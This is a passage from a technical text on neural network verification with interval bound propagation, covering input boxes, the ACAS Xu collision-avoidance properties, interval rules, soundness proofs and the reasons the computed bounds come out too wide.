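The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, √(x₁² + … + xₙ²). A precondition that allows images within l2 distance r of c limits the total change instead of the change per pixel. If one pixel changes by r, the others cannot change at all. The smallest box around this l2 ball has sides [cᵢ − r, cᵢ + r]. This box is the l∞ ball of radius r, in which every pixel can change by r at once. A proof over the box is valid for the l2 ball, but the box also contains many images outside the ball, so a network may satisfy the original property and fail on the box.

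Text causes a different kind of over-covering. A language network receives each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, and a robustness property may allow each word to be replaced by its synonyms. Suppose each embedding has just two numbers, and "good" is (0.6, 0.2), "great" is (0.8, 0.5) and "fine" is (0.3, 0.4). The smallest box around the three is ([0.3, 0.8], [0.2, 0.5]). Nearly all of its points correspond to no word. If "poor" were at (0.5, 0.3), it would lie inside the box, and a network that correctly treats "poor" differently from "good" would violate the property at that point.

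However, a single box covers all 5^10 = 9,765,625 versions of a sentence with ten replaceable words and five options for each. The choices at different positions are independent, so the box loses no relation between positions. It over-covers only because the range around each word's options also includes vectors that are not the embedding of any option.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The collision-avoidance network in the earlier examples belongs to ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on turns. Its developers first stored the advice in a table, which Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) describe in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. The table has a score for each of five advisories at 120 million combinations of seven quantities:

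- the distance ρ to the intruder
- the direction θ of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading ψ, also relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed v_own
- the intruder's speed v_int
- the time τ until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height
- the previous advisory.

The advisories are to do nothing, called "clear of conflict", or to turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The 600 million scores take up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers, so Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce them, which reduced the storage by a factor of about 1,000.

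Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, verified a version made up of 45 networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of τ. Each network has the remaining five quantities as inputs, five scores as outputs, and 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. The lowest score determines the advisory, whereas the highest does in the table that Julian and colleagues describe. If the two aircraft are at the same altitude, τ is 0 and only five of the networks are needed (*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, 2022).

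The earlier example with a distant and much slower intruder is the first of ten properties that Katz and colleagues define. Its three one-sided limits become a box only after intersection with the bounded domains:

| Input | Bounded domain | Condition | Interval in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ (feet) | [0, 60,760] | ρ ≥ 55,947.691 | [55,947.691, 60,760] |
| θ (radians) | [−π, π] | none | [−π, π] |
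| ψ (radians) | [−π, π] | none | [−π, π] |
| v_own (feet per second) | [100, 1,200] | v_own ≥ 1,145 | [1,145, 1,200] |
| v_int (feet per second) | [0, 1,200] | v_int ≤ 60 | [0, 60] |

Katz and colleagues explicitly list domains only for the angles. But their seventh property, that a network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large, limits all five inputs to exactly these ranges, with π written as 3.141592. The software company MathWorks gives the same ranges in its documentation of the networks. The box for the first property fills about 0.02% of the domain.

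Adding the missing limits changes the claim slightly. An intruder 70,000 feet away meets the original condition but lies outside the box, so a proof over the box does not apply to it. The limit of 60,760 feet also isn't used throughout the paper, since the sixth property allows distances up to 62,000 feet. Anyone relying on such a proof has to make sure the aircraft never gives the network a distance above the limit used. Rounding π down causes a similar but much smaller gap, because the interval then omits a sliver of directions next to straight behind. An endpoint of 3.141593 would be safer.

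Some copies of the networks expect inputs that have been shifted and rescaled. For these copies, one can shift and rescale the endpoints of each interval in the same way, and the result is still an exact box.

The first property also shows how people fit a relation between inputs into a box. "Much slower than the aircraft itself" compares two speeds, but the formal condition limits each speed separately. The box in the table represents the formal condition exactly, but that condition covers less than the English wording. The limits guarantee a difference of at least 1,085 feet per second, but they exclude some pairs with a larger difference, such as 1,140 and 0. If the precondition were v_own − v_int ≥ 1,085, the allowed pairs would form a triangle with corners at (1,085, 0), (1,200, 0) and (1,200, 115). The smallest box around that triangle has twice its area and includes pairs that violate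 the condition, such as (1,085, 115), whose difference is only 970.

The sixth property requires a network to advise clear of conflict if the intruder is far enough away and θ lies either between 0.7 and π or between −π and −0.7. These two ranges need separate boxes, because a single box would include directions within about 40 degrees of straight ahead. The property also restricts ψ so that the intruder flies in almost exactly the opposite direction. The extra points would therefore represent intruders coming head-on, for which clear of conflict may be the wrong advice.

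### Inputs that never occur

A box contains every combination of the values in its intervals, but the inputs of a real system often depend on one another, and many combinations never occur. A claim can therefore be true of all real inputs but false for some other point in the box.

Suppose that two thermometers measure the same temperature, with readings x and y scaled to [0, 1], and that the readings never differ by more than 0.05. A small network warns of a fault if the first reading is much higher than the second:

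f(x, y) = relu(x − y − 0.1).

The output is always 0 on real inputs, but it reaches 0.9 on the unit square, at the point (1, 0). A complete verifier would also reject the claim that the output is always 0, because (1, 0) is a counterexample to the property as stated. Tighter bounds for the same box cannot help, because the precondition is too weak.

Categories cause the same problem. Networks commonly receive a category in one-hot form, with one input per value. Exactly one of these inputs is 1, and the others are 0. A category with five values has five valid input vectors. The smallest box around them is the five-dimensional unit cube, which has 32 corners, 27 of them invalid. The box also contains meaningless points between the corners, such as the one where every input is 0.5.

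The objection does not affect proofs that succeed, because the box contains the real inputs. It also matters less for some systems. The ACAS Xu table has scores for all combinations on its grid, so a box of encounters is close to what the designers had in mind. Some "impossible" combinations also occur when equipment fails. A broken thermometer could produce the reading (1, 0), and engineers who want guarantees for that case need the full square. The relation |x − y| ≤ 0.05 belongs in the precondition only if something guarantees it, because a proof that assumes the relation does not apply to inputs that violate it.

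If the relation between the inputs is reliable, one option is to add it to the precondition as a constraint, which can sometimes shrink the box before the analysis begins. *Constraint-based reachability* (Gotlieb, Denmat and Lazaar, 2013) gives the rule for x ≤ y. The upper limit of x becomes that of y if it was higher, and the lower limit of y becomes that of x if it was lower. For example, ([0.2, 0.9], [0.1, 0.6]) shrinks to ([0.2, 0.6], [0.2, 0.6]).

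Miné works through a case with three variables, X in [0, 10], Y in [2, 10] and Z in [3, 5], and the constraint X + Y − Z ≤ 0. Since Z is at most 5, X + Y is at most 5. Since Y is at least 2, X is at most 3, and since X is at least 0, Y is at most 5. The new box, ([0, 3], [2, 5], [3, 5]), has about 11% of the old volume. It still contains points that break the constraint, such as (3, 5, 3), but no smaller box contains all the points that satisfy it.

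Shrinking the box this way doesn't help with the thermometers, because each reading can still take any value from 0 to 1 and the unit square is already the smallest box. The verifier must instead track the constraint alongside the intervals or use a relational family. PyRAT, for example, can combine zonotopes with inequality constraints. Such methods keep more information but need more computation.

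One-hot inputs are harder to describe with constraints. Requiring the inputs to add up to 1 rules out many invalid points but still allows five inputs of 0.2 each. Katz and colleagues faced a similar problem in a proof about how hard verification is, where they needed inputs equal to 0 or 1 but could state only linear conditions. They let each input x range over [0, 1] and added a few ReLUs to the network, with a condition on the result that was meant to force x close to 0 or 1. Their printed condition, that relu(ε − x) + relu(x − 1 + ε) lies between 0 and ε, fails because it also allows x = 0.5, where the expression equals 0. The approach works with a different expression, x − 2·relu(x − 0.5), which on [0, 1] equals the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1. Requiring this distance to be at most ε leaves only values close to 0 or 1. A constraint solver can use such a condition, but a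 single pass of interval arithmetic cannot.

The other approach is to cover the valid inputs with several boxes and verify each one. For a one-hot category, this is exact if each value gets its own box. The 45 ACAS Xu networks do much the same by design, since the previous advisory and τ select a network instead of being inputs to it. A property that should hold for every previous advisory and τ becomes 45 separate problems, none of which contains an invalid category.

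For the thermometers, 20 boxes are enough to prove the claim. Each box pairs an interval of x of width 0.05 with the values of y that are possible for it. For instance, when x lies in [0.50, 0.55], y must lie in [0.45, 0.60]. In that box x − y is at most 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1, so f is 0 throughout, and the same is true of the other 19 boxes. Together the boxes cover 14.5% of the square, while the real inputs fill 9.75% of it.

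The number of boxes depends mainly on how many quantities can vary freely. Ten thermometers measuring the same temperature need only a short row of boxes, because all ten readings depend on one number. Twenty independent yes-or-no categories have 2^20 combinations, so covering each one separately takes more than a million boxes. Both replies also require someone to write down which inputs can occur. Nobody can do this for images, so Lemesle and colleagues concentrate on local robustness. The boxes for this property include images that no camera would take, and they are meant to, because an attacker could supply such images.

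## Passing an interval vector through the network

Once the precondition is a box, the verifier needs a second box that contains every output the network can produce from inputs in the first. It runs the network in the usual order but puts an interval in place of each number. The interval version of an operation is called its interval extension, and it must include every possible result. This layer-by-layer calculation is called interval bound propagation (IBP).

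### Rules for single operations

Suppose that x lies in [l, u] and y lies in [p, q]. The smallest possible sum is l + p and the largest is u + q, so

[l, u] + [p, q] = [l + p, u + q].

Multiplying by a constant w keeps the endpoints in order if w is positive or 0 and swaps them if w is negative:

w·[l, u] = [wl, wu] if w ≥ 0, and [wu, wl] if w < 0.

For example, −2·[1, 3] = [−6, −2]. Subtraction combines the two rules, so [l, u] − [p, q] = [l − q, u − p].

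The product of two intervals needs all four products of their endpoints:

[l, u]·[p, q] = [min S, max S], where S = {lp, lq, up, uq}.

Albarghouthi gives an example in which using fewer than four endpoint products fails. For [−1, 1]·[−3, −2], multiplying the lower endpoints gives 3 and multiplying the upper endpoints gives −2, which are in the wrong order to form an interval. The four products are 3, 2, −3 and −2, so the correct result is [−3, 3]. Four products are always enough because, for fixed y, xy is linear in x, so its extremes occur at x = l or x = u. With x fixed at either endpoint, the same argument applies to y.

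All these results are exact as long as x and y can vary independently. An ordinary affine layer multiplies only by constants, so it doesn't need the four-product rule. The rule is needed in networks that multiply the outputs of two layers together, and when the weights are intervals.

### Affine layers

An affine unit computes w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. The rules for scaling and addition already give its interval, but there is a shorter formula. Let cⱼ and rⱼ be the centre and radius of input j, and write xⱼ = cⱼ + dⱼ, where the deviation dⱼ lies between −rⱼ and rⱼ. Then

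Σ wⱼxⱼ + b = (Σ wⱼcⱼ + b) + Σ wⱼdⱼ.

The part in brackets is the unit's ordinary output at the centre of the box. The other part is largest when dⱼ = rⱼ for every positive weight and dⱼ = −rⱼ for every negative one, and it then equals Σ |wⱼ|rⱼ. Reversing all the deviations gives the smallest value, −Σ |wⱼ|rⱼ. For a whole layer, the new centres and radii are

c′ = Wc + b, r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W without its minus signs. The bias moves the box but doesn't change its size.

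Suppose a unit has weights 2 and −3 and bias 1, with x₁ in [0, 1] and x₂ in [1, 3]. The input intervals have centres 0.5 and 2 and radii 0.5 and 1. The output interval has centre 2·0.5 − 3·2 + 1 = −4 and radius 2·0.5 + 3·1 = 4, so the output lies in [−8, 0]. The unit reaches both limits, −8 at (0, 3) and 0 at (1, 1).

The same interval also follows directly from the endpoints, as in Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, where interval bounds help to explain a network's predictions:

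l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b, u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

Here W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. Convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, are also affine, so both forms work for them.

### Activation functions

If an activation function σ is increasing, a larger input never gives a smaller output, and the endpoints are all that matters:

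σ([l, u]) = [σ(l), σ(u)].

This condition holds for the ReLU, the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. The ReLU leaves an interval with no negative values unchanged and maps one with no positive values to [0, 0]. If the interval contains both negative and positive values, the ReLU is unstable and the result is [0, u]. For a decreasing function, the two endpoints swap places.

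Some newer activation functions fall and then rise, such as the SiLU, t/(1 + e^(−t)), which looks like a smoothed ReLU. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) includes a proof that the SiLU is negative for every t < 0 and has its global minimum at a negative input. The minimum is about −0.278, at t ≈ −1.278. On the interval [−3, 0], the endpoint rule gives about [−0.142, 0], which omits this minimum, so a verifier that used the rule could accept false properties as proven.

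For a function like this, the verifier must also evaluate σ at every turning point inside the interval and take the smallest and largest of all the values. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) requires bounds on the derivative of the GELU, another smooth variant of the ReLU. This derivative falls until −√2, rises until √2, and then falls again, so its extremes on [l, u] can occur only at l, at u, or at whichever of these two turning points lie between them.

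Another method writes σ as the difference of two increasing functions, σ = g − h, and bounds each separately:

σ([l, u]) ⊆ [g(l) − h(u), g(u) − h(l)].

*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses this decomposition, with a warning that it may loosen the bounds. For example, the absolute value can be written as |x| = max(0, x) − min(0, x), where both parts are increasing. On [−1, 1] the parts lie in [0, 1] and [−1, 0], so their difference lies in [0, 2]. Checking the endpoints and the turning point at 0 gives the exact range, [0, 1].

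*Learning Quasi-LPV Models and Robust Control Invariant Sets with Reduced Conservativeness* (2025), a paper on control systems, says that interval bound propagation is limited to monotonic activations and that the alternatives might require a lot of computation. But this limitation applies only to the endpoint rule. If the turning points of a non-monotonic activation are known, an interval pass needs only a few extra evaluations per unit.

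### A worked network

The following network has two inputs, two ReLUs and one output:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂, y = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂).

Let both inputs range over [0, 1]. All centres and radii are then 0.5. The centre of z₁ is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, the centre of z₂ is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and both radii are 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Hence z₁ lies in [0, 2] and z₂ in [−1, 1]. The first ReLU leaves its interval unchanged, and the second, which is unstable, returns [0, 1]. The last step is a subtraction:

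[0, 2] − [0, 1] = [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2].

The exact image takes a little more thought. Neither input is negative, so z₁ is never negative and ReLU(z₁) = x₁ + x₂. There are two cases for the other ReLU:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then ReLU(z₂) = x₁ − x₂, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂.
- If x₁ < x₂, then ReLU(z₂) = 0, so y = x₁ + x₂.

Both expressions lie between 0 and 2 on the square. Every value in that range occurs, because y = 2t at the point (t, t). The exact image is therefore [0, 2].

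| Quantity | Interval from the pass | Exact range |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| z₂ | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| ReLU(z₁) | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| ReLU(z₂) | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| y | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] |

The first four intervals are exact, and the last step adds the excess width of 1. The subtraction rule treats ReLU(z₁) and ReLU(z₂) as independent, so its interval includes 0 − 1 = −1, even though no input gives both ReLU(z₁) = 0 and ReLU(z₂) = 1.

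### Proofs of soundness and monotonicity

Let f₁, …, f_K be the layers of a network and F₁, …, F_K their interval extensions. The pass starts from the input box B₀ and computes B₁ = F₁(B₀), B₂ = F₂(B₁) and so on up to the output box B_K. For every input x in B₀, the values an ordinary run produces after k layers lie in B_k.

The proof is by induction on k. For k = 0, the claim is just that x lies in B₀. Suppose the numbers after k layers form a point v in B_k. The next layer maps v to f_{k+1}(v). Since F_{k+1} is an interval extension, its result on B_k contains f_{k+1}(v), so the claim also holds after k + 1 layers. For k = K, the claim is that B_K contains f(x).

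The argument requires only that each layer have a sound rule, so a verifier can support a new kind of layer by adding one rule. A single faulty rule, however, can invalidate every proof that uses it. For networks that add the output of one layer to that of a much later one, the induction runs over the individual operations in the order the computer performs them. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) contains a version for the rounded numbers that computers use.

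The pass is also monotone, meaning that if B ⊆ B′, the output box from B is contained in the one from B′. Soundness alone doesn't guarantee this, because a sound rule may return a needlessly wide interval for the smaller box. But the affine rule and the activation rules based on endpoints and turning points return the smallest box around the layer's exact image. If B ⊆ B′, the exact image of B lies inside that of B′, so any box that contains the image of B′ also contains the smallest box around the image of B. Each layer therefore keeps the smaller box inside the larger one, and so does the whole network. The rule for a difference g − h is also monotone, because raising l and lowering u can only raise its lower limit and reduce its upper one.

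In the worked network, shrinking both inputs to [0, 0.5] gives y in [−0.5, 1], which is inside [−1, 2]. Shrinking the input box can also leave the output box unchanged. For ReLU(x − 2), every input box within [0, 1] gives [0, 0].

Monotonicity gives another proof of soundness. The box [x, x] has radius 0 in every coordinate, so the rules above reproduce an ordinary run on x exactly, and the output box is the single point f(x). By monotonicity, f(x) lies inside the output box for any box that contains x.

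### The cost of a pass

An ordinary run multiplies each layer's inputs by W once. The centre and radius form uses two such products, one with W and one with |W|, while the endpoint form as written uses four. Activation functions are easier to apply to endpoints, so *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) switches between the two forms. Switching adds only a few operations per unit, while a fully connected layer has a multiplication for every weight. Gowal and colleagues put the total computation at about two ordinary runs.

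With 50 units in each hidden layer, an ACAS Xu network has 250 + 5·2,500 + 250 = 13,000 weights. An ordinary run therefore takes 13,000 multiplications, and an interval pass takes about 26,000. Running the network on the grid of 10^10 test points from the first section would take 1.3 × 10^14 multiplications and still leave the inputs between those points untested. However, the bounds from an interval pass may be too wide to be useful, so the comparison is fair only when a single pass settles the question.

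### Reading the output box

The output box proves a property if it lies inside the set of allowed outputs, and refutes it if the two have no point in common. Otherwise the pass leaves the question undecided. For the worked network, with y in [−1, 2], four properties give these verdicts:

| Property | True on the whole square? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| y ≤ 2.5 | yes | proved |
| y ≥ 3 | no | refuted |
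| y ≥ 0 | yes | undecided |
| y ≤ 1 | no | undecided |

An interval pass can refute a property only if the property fails for every input in the box, even though one counterexample is enough to refute it. Ordinary runs on single inputs are usually a better way to find counterexamples. For example, a run at (1, 1) gives y = 2, which refutes y ≤ 1. The property y ≥ 0 is true for the whole box, so no run will find a counterexample, and the verifier needs tighter bounds to prove it.

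With several outputs, a single coordinate can put the whole box outside the allowed set. If the second score must be below 10 and its interval is [12, 15], the box is outside the set whatever the other intervals are.

The comparison is simpler if the property is expressed as a number that must not be negative. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, define this number as a function g of the network's input and output and treat g as part of the network. A lower bound of at least 0 on g proves the property, and an upper bound below 0 refutes it. For y ≤ 1, g = 1 − y has bounds [−1, 2], so the result is again undecided. This form also allows properties that relate several outputs.

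### Comparing the scores of a classifier

Robustness is a property of this kind, since it compares a classifier's scores. The direct test is whether the lower limit of label A's score is above the upper limit of every other score. If it is, the network gives label A throughout the box. In ACAS Xu, the lowest score determines the advisory, so the test is whether the upper limit of one advisory's score is below the lower limit of every other score.

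This test can fail even when the answer is clear. Suppose that a classifier has the two ReLUs of the worked network, with outputs h₁ in [0, 2] and h₂ in [0, 1], and computes the scores

s_A = h₁ + h₂ + 1 and s_B = h₁.

The intervals are [1, 4] for s_A and [0, 2] for s_B. They overlap, so the test is inconclusive. But s_B − s_A = −h₂ − 1, which lies in [−2, −1], so s_A is always at least 1 higher than s_B. The separate intervals overlap only because they allow h₁ to be 0 in one score and 2 in the other.

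The remedy is to subtract the scores before computing any interval for them. Let w_A and w_B be the rows of weights for the two scores, and b_A and b_B their biases. Then

s_B − s_A = (w_B − w_A)·h + (b_B − b_A).

The difference s_B − s_A is a single affine unit, so it can replace the two scores in the last layer. Its interval has the same centre as the difference of the two separate intervals, but its radius is Σ |w_Bj − w_Aj|rⱼ instead of Σ (|w_Bj| + |w_Aj|)rⱼ. The new radius is never larger, because |a − b| ≤ |a| + |b|. If a hidden unit's two weights have the same sign, its contribution to the radius falls by twice the smaller absolute weight times the unit's radius. Otherwise its contribution stays the same. In the example, h₁ has weight 1 in both scores and radius 1, so the upper limit of s_B − s_A falls by 2, from 1 to −1.

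Gowal and colleagues call this step the elision of the last layer. It adds almost no computation, since a classifier with ten labels needs nine differences instead of ten scores. It works only at the last layer, because activation functions prevent the same cancellation in earlier layers. In the worked network, for example, the output y is already the difference of two scores, ReLU(z₁) and ReLU(z₂), but the interval pass still cannot prove that y ≥ 0.

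Many classifiers finish with a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each e^(sᵢ) by the sum of all of them. A softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so the verifier can ignore it when only the label matters. To bound the probability of A itself, it can use the fact that this probability rises with A's score and falls when any other score rises. The lowest probability that the score intervals permit is therefore

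e^(l_A) / (e^(l_A) + Σ e^(uⱼ)), with the sum over all other labels j.

For the intervals [1, 4] and [0, 2], this gives a lower limit of e/(e + e²), or about 0.27, on the probability of A. With two labels, that probability is also 1/(1 + e^(s_B − s_A)), so the bound s_B − s_A ≤ −1 raises the lower limit to about 0.73.

### Intervals on the weights

The same arithmetic works if the weights are intervals too, rather than fixed numbers. Each weight interval multiplies an input interval by the four-product rule, and the sums and activations work as before. The result contains the output for every choice of weights within their intervals.

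For example, let f = v·ReLU(wx), with x = 2, w in [1, 2] and v in [−1, 3]. Then wx lies in [2, 4], and the ReLU leaves it unchanged. Multiplying the endpoints of this interval by the endpoints of v gives −2, −4, 6 and 12, so f lies in [−4, 12].

Intervals can be placed on the inputs, the weights, or both. Passing a box of inputs through fixed weights covers one network at every point in the box. If the weights are intervals and the input is fixed, the pass covers many networks but only at that input, so a proof does not extend to the inputs around it. When both are intervals, the pass covers every network in the weight box at every point in the input box.

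Kwon and colleagues used interval weights in 1994 to approximate functions of interval data. In verification, interval weights have two other uses. They let a smaller network replace a large one, and they cover changes that someone may later make to a network.

### Merging neurons into a smaller network

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, shrink a ReLU network by merging groups of hidden units in the same layer. The weight between two merged units is an interval, the hull of all the original weights between the two groups multiplied by the number of units in the source group. If two units feed two others with weights 7, 10, 8 and 11, the hull is [7, 11] and the merged weight is [14, 22]. The merged bias is the unscaled hull of the original biases.

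The factor is needed because each original unit adds a contribution to the next layer, while the merged unit adds only one. In the paper's counterexample, a small network returns 2 for an input of 1, but the merged network returns only 1 if the factor is missing. Verifying the merged network in place of the original would then be unsound.

The soundness proof replaces the values of the merged units by their average. Suppose that n units have values v₁, …, vₙ with average v̄, and weights w₁, …, wₙ into the next unit. If no value is negative, then

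n·min(wᵢ)·v̄ ≤ Σ wᵢvᵢ ≤ n·max(wᵢ)·v̄.

So a single unit with the average value v̄ can make the same contribution, given a suitable weight between n·min(wᵢ) and n·max(wᵢ). The paper states this step for all real numbers, but it can fail when the values have mixed signs. For example, values 1 and −1 with weights 1 and 0 contribute 1, but their average is 0, which contributes nothing at any weight. The theorem still holds because ReLU outputs are never negative.

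*Abstract Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2020) examines the effect of other activation functions. Its example network has one input x, two hidden units that receive x and −x, and three outputs: the sum of the hidden values, the first value alone and the second alone. With ReLUs and x = 1, the outputs are 1, 1 and 0. Merging the hidden units leaves one, with an input weight in [−1, 1] and output weights in [2, 2], [0, 2] and [0, 2]. Choosing 0.5 for the input weight and 2, 2 and 0 for the output weights reproduces the original outputs.

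If the ReLU is replaced by a leaky ReLU, which halves negative inputs instead of cutting them to 0, the original outputs become 0.5, 1 and −0.5. The merged network cannot produce these outputs with any choice of weights, because all its outputs are one hidden value multiplied by nonnegative weights, so no two can have opposite signs. Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that merging is sound if the activation function is continuous and never negative. For other functions, they add a constant to the activation so that it is never negative on the bounded region, then subtract the constant's effect in the next layer. For tanh, whose values are always above −1, the constant can be 1. This repair adds at most one unit per layer.

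The failure concerns the exact set of outputs that the merged network can produce, but a plain interval pass through that network remains sound for any increasing activation function, including the leaky ReLU. By induction, the interval of a merged unit contains the value vᵢ of each original unit in its group. Each product wᵢvᵢ then lies in the interval I obtained by multiplying the hull of the weights wᵢ by the merged unit's interval. The sum of n such products therefore lies in nI, which is what the merged weight gives. In the leaky example, the hidden interval at x = 1 is [−0.5, 1] and each output interval is [−1, 2], which contains 0.5, 1 and −0.5.

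The same argument shows that an interval pass through the merged network can never give tighter bounds than a pass through the original. Merging the two hidden units of the worked network gives input weights [1, 1] and [−1, 1] and an output weight of 2·[−1, 1] = [−2, 2]. On the unit square, the merged unit's value lies in [−1, 2] before the ReLU and [0, 2] after it. The resulting bounds on y are [−4, 4], compared with [−1, 2] for the original network.

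Merging therefore helps little before interval arithmetic, which is already fast, but it can help before a slower method. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal passed their merged networks to Gurobi, an optimisation program that finds the exact output range of the merged network. On an ACAS Xu network, Gurobi did not finish without merging. They tried sizes from 2 to 32 merged units, with 30 random groupings for each. More units gave a lower upper limit on the output but took longer to solve. With two merged units, the upper limit varied by a factor of 2 depending on the grouping. A violation that Gurobi finds needs to be checked by running the original network, because it may come from a combination of weights that does not match the original.

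### Bounding a range of updates

Developers often retrain a network after deployment, which changes its weights and normally invalidates earlier proofs. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, avoid this by proving in advance that the network keeps a minimum level of performance on its original task for every choice of weights in a box. For each of a set of test inputs, they bound the outputs over all the weights in the box. They report that this takes at most four times as much computation as an ordinary run.

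An optimisation procedure then looks for a large box in which the property holds. Anyone can retrain the network on any data with any algorithm, as long as the new weights end up in the box. If a weight falls outside its interval, it is moved to the nearest endpoint. For example, if the safe interval is [0.30, 0.42] and retraining gives 0.50, the network uses 0.42. The guarantee covers only the original task, so the network may do badly on the new one.

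The interval proof applies to the test inputs, and a statistical argument extends it to other inputs from the same source. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 test inputs provably keep the correct label for every set of weights in the box. Test accuracy is then at least 95% after any permitted update. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, accuracy on the whole population is at least about 90.2% with 99% confidence, provided that the test inputs are a random sample and nobody used them to choose the box. Unlike a proof over a box of inputs, this guarantee concerns average accuracy and allows errors on individual inputs.

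The bounds become looser in deeper and wider networks. Intervals on early weights loosen them most, because every later layer computes with the widened results. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the safe intervals for early layers can shrink until those layers are effectively frozen. In their experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, they trained the image network ResNet18 on the first task and then updated only its last layer. For a single test input, the score bounds are then exact, because the numbers entering the last layer are fixed and each weight affects only one score.

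## Why the computed bounds are too wide

An interval pass never leaves out a possible output, but it usually includes some impossible ones. In the worked network above, the output lies between 0 and 2, but the pass returned [−1, 2]. The excess width has two causes. The dependency problem arises when a calculation uses the same quantity more than once and treats each use as a separate quantity. The wrapping effect arises when a layer tilts the set of possible values and the next layer starts from an upright box around that set.

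### The dependency problem

If x lies in [0, 1], then x − x is always 0. The subtraction rule gives

[0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1].

Interval subtraction treats its two inputs as independent, even when both represent the same number. If x lies in [0, 1], the computed interval for x − x therefore has to include 0 − 1 and 1 − 0. For an input interval of width w, the computed result has width 2w and the exact result has width 0.

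The problem cannot occur if each variable appears only once in an expression, because the parts that each operation combines then vary independently and every step is exact. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a network that computes 2x − x. For x in [0, 1], interval arithmetic returns [−1, 2], but simplifying the expression to x first gives the exact range, [0, 1].

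Formulas that are equal in ordinary algebra can therefore have different interval bounds. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, need to show that a certain quantity is never positive, as part of a proof that a controller makes nearby paths of a system converge. In simplified notation, the quantity can be written in two ways:

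2a²c + 2ab + a² = 2a(b + a(c + 0.5)).

With a in [0.5, 1], b in [−2, −1.5] and c in [−1, 1], the left side gives [−5.75, 1.5], which leaves the question open, while the right side gives [−5, 0], which completes the proof. The second interval is also the exact range, even though a still appears twice there, so a repeated variable doesn't always make the bounds too wide.

Rewriting the expression rarely helps with a whole network. In a fully connected network, every input feeds every unit of the first layer and reaches the output along many paths, and the activation functions prevent most algebraic simplifications.

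### The wrapping effect

Rotating the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] by 45° turns it into a diamond whose corners lie on the axes, √2 from the centre. The smallest upright box around the diamond is √2 times as wide as the original square and has twice the diamond's area. An interval pass continues with this box, so the next rotation also turns the added corners, and the next box is wider by another factor of √2. Eight rotations of 45° make a full circle, so the exact image is the original square, but the computed box is (√2)^8 = 16 times as wide.

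Splitting a rotation into smaller turns makes the bounds wider. A rotation by an angle θ multiplies the width of a square box by |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which is only about 1.017 for 1°, but the 360 such turns in a full circle multiply the width by about 480. *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is a familiar problem in computing guaranteed solutions of differential equations, where shorter time steps can lead to wider bounds.

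The two causes overlap because wrapping is a dependency problem between coordinates. After one 45° rotation, the coordinates are (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and (x₁ + x₂)/√2. Both depend on x₁ and x₂, but the next rotation combines them as if they were independent. This is easy to miss because each formula within a rotation uses each coordinate only once, and the repetition appears only when several layers are considered together.

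### One affine layer is exact

A single affine layer applied to a box adds no excess width to any of its outputs. As shown in the derivation of the affine rule, each unit reaches both computed limits, at opposite corners of the box. The unit's value changes continuously along the line between these corners, so it takes every value in between, and no narrower interval would be sound.

A continuous increasing activation function, such as the ReLU, maps an exact range to an exact range. The bounds on each unit of the first hidden layer are therefore exact both before and after the activation. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes a program, Luna, that uses this fact to save time. Luna computes both interval bounds and linear bounds, which take longer to compute, but it skips the linear bounds for the first affine layer.

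The box for the whole layer can still be too large, because different units may reach their limits at different corners of the input region. In the worked network, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ ranges over [0, 2] and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ over [−1, 1], so the box has area 4. The exact image of the unit square is a tilted square with corners (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1, −1), which has area 2. When z₁ = 0, z₂ must also be 0, but the box includes every z₂ from −1 to 1. If each input affects at most one unit, the units vary independently and the box is exact as well.

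### How the excess grows with depth

The growth is easiest to calculate for a deep linear network, which has affine layers and no activation functions. Let r be the vector of input radii. An interval pass through L layers gives the output radii

|W_L| … |W₂| |W₁| r.

The whole network is also a single affine map with the matrix W_L … W₂W₁, and one affine layer is exact, so the true radii are

|W_L … W₂W₁| r.

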